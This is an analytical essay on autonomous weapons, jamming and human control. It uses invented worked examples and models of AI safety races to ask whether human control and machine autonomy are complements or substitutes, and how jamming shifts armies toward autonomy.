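The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have produced a more promising answer to jamming. States can require limits on where the weapon operates, for how long and against what, instead of requiring a person to watch the attack.

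Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons by type of target and by the duration, area and scale of their use, and would keep them away from places where civilians are present. It would also require that people be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time, which is the only requirement that jamming directly defeats.

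A rough calculation shows how much limits on a drone's search area and time can reduce mistakes. Suppose that after a commander last checks an area, one civilian truck an hour drives into each square kilometre of it. A drone that searches 4 square kilometres for 10 minutes could meet 0.7 of these trucks on average, while one that searches 100 square kilometres for an hour could meet 100. If the software mistakes 5% of civilian trucks for military ones, the first drone would misidentify a truck about once in 30 flights, and the second could misidentify about five on every flight.

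The limits still depend on the drone's own equipment, some of which the enemy can attack.

| Limit | What enforces it without a link | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A clock on board | Very little, though civilians can still arrive before time runs out |
| Area | The drone's navigation | Spoofing, or drift when satellite navigation fails |
| Type of target | Recognition software | Decoys and civilian vehicles that look military |
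| Number of attacks | The number of drones launched, if each can strike only once | Several drones attacking the same wrong target |
| Human supervision | Nothing | Jamming |

A time limit is therefore the most robust, and it also restricts how far a drone with faulty navigation can stray. An area limit is weakest where the enemy jams satellite navigation as well as the control link. The Shaheds that scattered over Kyiv had presumably been given much more precise targets than the city as a whole.

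States agree more on these limits than on a treaty. The United States has opposed new binding rules and prefers the word "judgment" to "control". Yet in 2023 it joined several allies in proposing that states limit the targets, duration and area of operation of autonomous weapons where necessary. Russia argues that existing law is enough, but it has also listed such limits among the ways to exercise control. In November 2025, both countries voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that more than 150 countries supported.

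China has called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. To count, a weapon must be impossible to stop once it starts and able to learn and expand its own abilities. A drone without an antenna meets the first condition, but hardly any known weapon meets the second. Within Ukraine, the defence ministry relies on a person to verify the target in the final stages, a safeguard that jamming removes.

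The UN expert group held its last scheduled session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Its meetings that year produced an agreed definition, which Lundgren and Wood describe as close to the Pentagon's. The main addition is that the weapon must be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". They consider this far too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. The words "capable of" in the definition would also seem to cover a drone that can choose its own targets after jamming cuts its link, even on a flight when its pilot stays in control throughout.

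A definition does not restrict anything by itself. The convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026, was to decide what to do next. The convention works by consensus, so either Russia or the United States could block a treaty there, even one containing only limits that both have endorsed in principle.

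## Are human control and capability substitutes or complements?

States would find limits on autonomous weapons easier to accept if human control made their weapons better. Whether it does depends on how control and autonomy work together, and economists have a simple test for that. Let V be the military value of a weapon, H the amount of live human control and A the amount of machine autonomy. Control and autonomy are complements if more H raises the gain from adding A, and substitutes if more H lowers it. For smooth quantities, the test is the sign of ∂²V/∂H∂A, which is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. If a weapon either has each feature or lacks it, the two are complements when:

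V(both) − V(control only) > V(autonomy only) − V(neither)

This is different from a trade-off, in which having more of one thing means having less of another. A bomber can lift only so much, so every tonne of fuel takes the place of a tonne of bombs. Fuel and bombs are still complements, because the bombs are useless if the aircraft can't reach the target. Similarly, a radio adds weight to a drone and getting approval takes time, but this doesn't show that a more autonomous drone gains less from human control.

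### Three designs for one drone

The numbers in this example are invented. A hit on the right target is worth 1 and a hit on a wrong target is worth −c. The control link lasts until impact with probability q and until lock-on with probability r.

| Design | Value per drone | If c = 2, q = 0.2, r = 0.9 | Same, but c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control until impact | q(0.6 − 0.02c) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
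| Human choice, then machine guidance | r(0.55 − 0.03c) | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Full autonomy | 0.5 − 0.10c | 0.30 | 0 |

With a working link, a pilot hits the right target 60% of the time and a wrong one 2% of the time. In the mixed design, the pilot chooses the target from farther away and can't correct a mistake, so the drone hits the right target slightly less often and a wrong one slightly more often. The fully autonomous drone needs no link but hits a wrong target 10% of the time.

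The mixed design does better because the link has to survive only until lock-on. Full autonomy does better only if r falls below about 0.61 (0.30/0.49). This break-even point depends heavily on c, the penalty for a wrong target. With no penalty, full autonomy does better whenever r is below 0.91. At c = 4, r must be below 0.23, and at c = 5 full autonomy has zero value, so it never does better.

To apply the formal test, suppose that a drone with neither a pilot nor any autonomy is worth nothing against a moving truck. Adding autonomy to that drone raises its value by 0.30. Adding machine guidance to a remotely controlled drone raises its value from 0.11 to 0.44, a gain of 0.33. Because the second gain is slightly larger, control and autonomy are weak complements here. They become substitutes if c falls below about 1.6, if r falls below 0.84, or if q rises above 0.25, since a pilot with a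 link that good has less need of guidance.

Human control and autonomy can be substitutes and still be worth combining. If r is 0.7, they are substitutes by the formal test, but the mixed design is worth 0.34 and full autonomy is worth 0.30. So evidence that autonomy can replace some human control doesn't show that an army should remove the human.

The comparison also slightly understates the value of human control, because a drone that can choose its own target can also wait for a person to choose one. Suppose it uses the pilot's choice if the link lasts until lock-on and otherwise chooses for itself. Its value is then r(0.55 − 0.03c) + (1 − r)(0.5 − 0.10c), or 0.47 with the original numbers. This is better than full autonomy at any r above zero, as long as a human choice is better than a machine's when both are available. An army would need some other reason to leave the human out altogether,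 such as a shortage of pilots or the risk that radio signals give the drone away. But if c is above 5, the drone should break off when it loses its link, because its own choices do more harm than good.

### Control as a cost

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists three ways human operators limit weapons. A person can control only one drone, decides at human speed, and may refuse an unethical order. The survey gives speed, cost and resistance to jamming as the main reasons for autonomy. An army that wants to launch fifty drones at once has a good case for removing the first two limits. The third is different, because a commander may see refusal as a defect, but it would be a safeguard to the people under attack.

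*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes control and autonomy as inherently in conflict. The paper calls it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then limit them to satisfy requirements for human control. It proposes "command" instead, modelled on how officers delegate to subordinates who have some freedom to act.

That comparison supports delegation, but it doesn't show that control and autonomy are substitutes. A captain who can reach a lieutenant by radio can safely give the lieutenant more freedom, because the captain can pass on news or call off the attack. The radio makes the lieutenant's initiative more useful. Control and initiative conflict only if the captain uses the radio to approve every step.

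American policy has lately given more weight to speed. In a January 2026 memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment here means that an AI does what people intend.) The Pentagon memo (Department of War, 2026) requires the department's leading AI projects to demonstrate progress every month, with a first demonstration by users within six months. These deadlines concern how fast the military adopts AI, and an army could quickly adopt a weapon that keeps a human pilot. But a tight schedule leaves less time to learn how often a weapon picks the wrong target, and the choice between designs depends on that error rate.

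### Control as a source of capability

The best-known argument that people and military AI are complements comes from Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). Machine learning makes predictions easier to produce, and when one input becomes easier to get, the other inputs it needs become more valuable. For example, when aerial video became easier to get, people who could interpret it became more valuable. Georgia Tech's summary of the paper divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. When a drone attacks a truck, the video is data and the label "truck" is a prediction. Deciding whether to hit the truck while it is parked beside a farmhouse takes judgment, and the drone's dive into the truck is the action.

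The argument is a convincing case for human judgment but a weaker one for live control, because an officer can also exercise judgment before launch. Live control helps only when the right decision depends on facts nobody knew at launch, such as who has just arrived at the target.

The worked example suggests that live control matters most when choosing the target. At c = 2, letting a person choose instead of the machine adds 0.19 per drone if the link lasts until lock-on, with 0.14 of that coming from avoiding wrong targets. Keeping the link from lock-on until impact adds another 0.07, of which only 0.02 comes from avoiding wrong targets. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an army could value a pilot's choice of target highly and care much less about a last-second recall.

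People may also notice when the battlefield has changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation cautions that machine learning can fail without warning in conditions unlike its training data. For instance, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not do well on images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. A pilot in an unfamiliar place may also make mistakes, but is more likely to realise that something looks odd.

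The link also helps the force improve its software. It transmits video of mistakes, such as puddles that the software classified as trucks, and developers can use that video to retrain the software. If a drone flies without a link and explodes, the recording is usually destroyed too. Another drone may film the result, but its video won't show how the first drone's software classified the target. Goldfarb and Lindsay count good data among the things that AI makes more valuable, and the data sent over the link can improve even the weapons that later fly without one.

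Commanders' trust may matter more than any of this, because a weapon has no value if they won't use it. Suppose an autonomous drone is worth 0.30 units per flight, but its commander will send it on only 40 of 100 missions because friendly troops are near the other targets. It delivers 12 units of value, while a mixed design that the commander will use on all 100 missions delivers 44. Distrust may be one reason Russia and Ukraine rarely use weapons that choose their own targets, though unreliability is a simpler explanation.

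Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that critics are wrong to consider only the machine's reliability, because the people who use it matter too. A tracker that often mistakes tractors for tanks may be acceptable in a minefield where nobody farms, if a careful officer decides where to send it.

But autonomy can also make people worse at checking the machine. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, describes a paradox in which AI adds value by taking over mental work, but people then lose the skills they need to check it. They also pay less attention to a machine that is usually right. Suppose one machine errs on 10% of targets, and its wary operator catches 80% of the errors. Another errs on only 4%, but its operator trusts it and catches only 20%. More errors get through with the more accurate machine, on 3.2% of targets compared with 2%.

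Control and autonomy could be complements when a weapon is new and become substitutes as operators lose practice. Training operators with planted errors might slow the shift, but an army would have to keep paying people whose work seems unnecessary most of the time.

### Who pays for a wrong target?

Everything so far depends on c, but the army that launches the drone may not suffer all of the loss that c measures. If the drone hits a decoy, the army loses a drone. If it hits a friendly vehicle, the army suffers the full loss. If it hits a civilian car, the people in the car and their families suffer most of the loss, while the army may lose some support abroad or face an investigation.

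Suppose striking a wrong target causes 10 units of harm, of which the army bears only 2, and jamming has reduced r to 0.5. Counting only its own share of the harm, the army values the mixed design at 0.25 and full autonomy at 0.30, so it chooses full autonomy. With all the harm counted, the mixed design is worth 0.13 and full autonomy −0.50, so the army's choice does more harm than good.

An army can bear more of the cost of a mistake later, but only if it identifies the mistake. After the strike on the school in Minab, US Central Command made dozens of changes to its targeting software, presumably at some expense. If nobody watched an attack, the army may never learn that its drone hit a civilian, and then c is close to zero in its calculations, however much harm the drone did.

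*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar problem among AI companies. In the model, each company gains from getting ahead but considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common speed limit would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4%. These figures follow from an assumed scenario and are not forecasts.

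In this scenario, the race for the prize explains about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes, and the uncounted danger explains the rest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the race explains 44%. One company's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. If armies behave similarly, holding each one accountable for its mistakes would help but would not remove the pressure to get ahead.

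### Racing with less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest well-known model of such a race. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

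If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The expected loss is ε/*n* among *n* equal teams, because the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that value exceeds 1, they keep full safety. The formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ = 1.

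| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer because a team has less to lose if its rival wins. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show that companies could lower enmity by agreeing to give away part of the winner's profits. In the full-information case, two companies that start at *e* = 1 could cut the risk from 67% to 42% by pledging half, if they valued the causes they gave to as highly as their own profits. Two armies at war seem to have nothing they could share in this way.

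The model assumes that safety lowers a team's score, so it can't show whether human control makes weapons worse. It also assumes that the winner loses everything in a disaster. An army whose drone hits a market doesn't lose everything, so it has less reason to be careful than the teams in the model.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, leave the relationship between safety and performance open. Each competitor buys computing power and divides it between the two. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance, and its safety is proportional to:

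(computing power spent on safety)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

The number θ sets the "safety tax", the performance a competitor gives up to make its system safe. If safety spending stays the same, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster at θ = 1, leaves them unchanged at θ = 0, and doubles them at θ = −1. Safety and performance always compete for the same budget, but when θ is negative, more performance also makes the system safer.

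Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ could be low or negative where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars. They add that how the owner uses the product also matters. A car that drives itself in cities as well as on highways does more, but is harder to make equally safe. The same is true of a drone with a larger search area, so even an army whose investments improve both performance and safety can face a safety tax when it decides where to send the drone.

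In this model, a large enough advantage for one competitor makes the outcome safe, because that competitor can win and still spend heavily on safety. A small advantage may not help and can make things worse. The model assumes that extra performance has no value once victory is certain. In war, better weapons also reduce a force's own losses, so even a dominant military power may keep pushing for performance.

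Armstrong and colleagues find that a race is safest when teams don't know how close it is, because teams that can see a close race cut safety to win it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find instead that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because the two companies in their model watch each other over time and each can hold back as long as the other does. Their model seems closer to an arms race. That would make restraint difficult for autonomous weapons, because a software update can let a drone choose its own targets without changing how it looks.

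Fudenberg and Koh also find that companies race when the risk of a disaster that hurts their own profits is low, and show restraint when it is high. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the losses to everyone else. By the same reasoning, armies whose mistakes mainly harm civilians would race.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) uses the drone war between Russia and Ukraine as an example of competition that overrides attempts at regulation. In Dasdan's framework, such competition is a trap only if each side does better by escalating, whatever the other does, and both would do better if neither escalated. The rapid growth in drone use fits the first condition. The second is much less certain, because Ukraine uses drones to make up for a shortage of soldiers and might have been worse off if both sides had held back.

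### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each participant playing a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone farther won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

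A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Choosing Unsafe half the time halved that risk. The table shows the average points for players who make the same choice in every round, and how often the 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Actual Unsafe choices |
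|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At 90%, two players who always chose Safe would earn almost nine times as much as two who always chose Unsafe, yet participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. That choice can be reasonable. A player who expects the other always to choose Unsafe gets 7 points by doing the same and only 5 by staying Safe, so each player needs some reason to trust the other.

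Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results.

The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis and is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out the participant's first choice of the game. When the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

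There is better evidence that people copied their opponents. In the main analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by a factor of about 1.9. But in a model that allowed for differences between pairs, the factor fell to 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may have come from pairs in which both people liked to take risks.

The experiment is useful mainly as a warning that raising the penalty for recklessness may not be enough. Every group faced a rival, so it can't show how people would have behaved without one. Only the winner could suffer from unsafe play, whereas in a war the danger often falls on bystanders, which gives each side even less reason to choose Safe.

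### Jamming sets the price of control

In these race models, the technology determines how much capability a side gives up for safety, but in a war the enemy can change that amount. A defender's jammer reduces q and r, so the attacker gives up more capability by keeping human control, while full autonomy is unaffected. In Jensen and colleagues' terms, the defender is raising the attacker's safety tax. A large salvo has a similar effect on a defending crew that approves each shot, because the attacker determines how long the crew has to decide.

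In the worked example, suppose the attacker has c = 2 and always picks the most valuable of the three designs.

| Defender's jamming | q | r | Attacker's best design | Right targets hit per 100 drones | Wrong targets hit per 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.9 | 0.9 | Remote control | 54 | 2 |
| Strong near the target | 0.2 | 0.9 | Human choice, then guidance | 50 | 3 |
| Also reaches many drones before lock-on | 0.2 | 0.65 | Human choice, then guidance | 36 | 2 |
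| Reaches half of them before lock-on | 0.2 | 0.5 | Full autonomy | 50 | 10 |

Jamming near the target would have cut hits by the remotely controlled drones to 12, but the attacker adapts and still gets 50. Jamming farther out protects the defender well until r drops below 0.61. The attacker then stops relying on the link and hits as many right targets as before, but several times as many wrong ones. If the wrong targets are the defender's own civilians, the defender would have been better off with a slightly weaker jammer.

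No real defender could tune its jamming so finely. The attacker would also need months or years of development to switch, while a jammer saves lives today. A drone that selects its own targets only when it loses the link would also make the threshold less sharp. At r = 0.5, a hundred such drones would hit about 52 right targets and 6 or 7 wrong ones. Still, the defender's jamming helps determine how dangerous the enemy's next weapons are to civilians.

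Jamming also hurts an army more if it takes wrong targets seriously. At r = 0.5, an attacker with c = 5 keeps the human choice and hits 28 right targets per 100 drones, while an attacker with c = 2 switches to full autonomy and hits 50. The more careful army therefore has a strong reason to buy cables and better radios, so that it can raise q and r without giving up the human choice.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, because a person can show compassion or disobey an order. Human control has also helped prevent nuclear war. But armies want to jam enemy drones, which takes that control away. An army under attack will not switch off its jammer to keep the enemy's pilot in control, so the shared interest in human control is more likely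 to produce agreements about weapons that don't depend on a jammable link, such as nuclear missiles.

A defender can also make autonomy less effective. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that an enemy can exploit reliance on autonomy by deceiving targeting software or corrupting its training data. In the example, suppose decoys cut the autonomous drone's hit rate from 50% to 35% but don't fool human pilots. Full autonomy is then worth 0.15 instead of 0.30, and the attacker leaves the choice to a human until r falls below about 0.31. Good decoys would let the defender jam much harder before the attacker switched to full autonomy.
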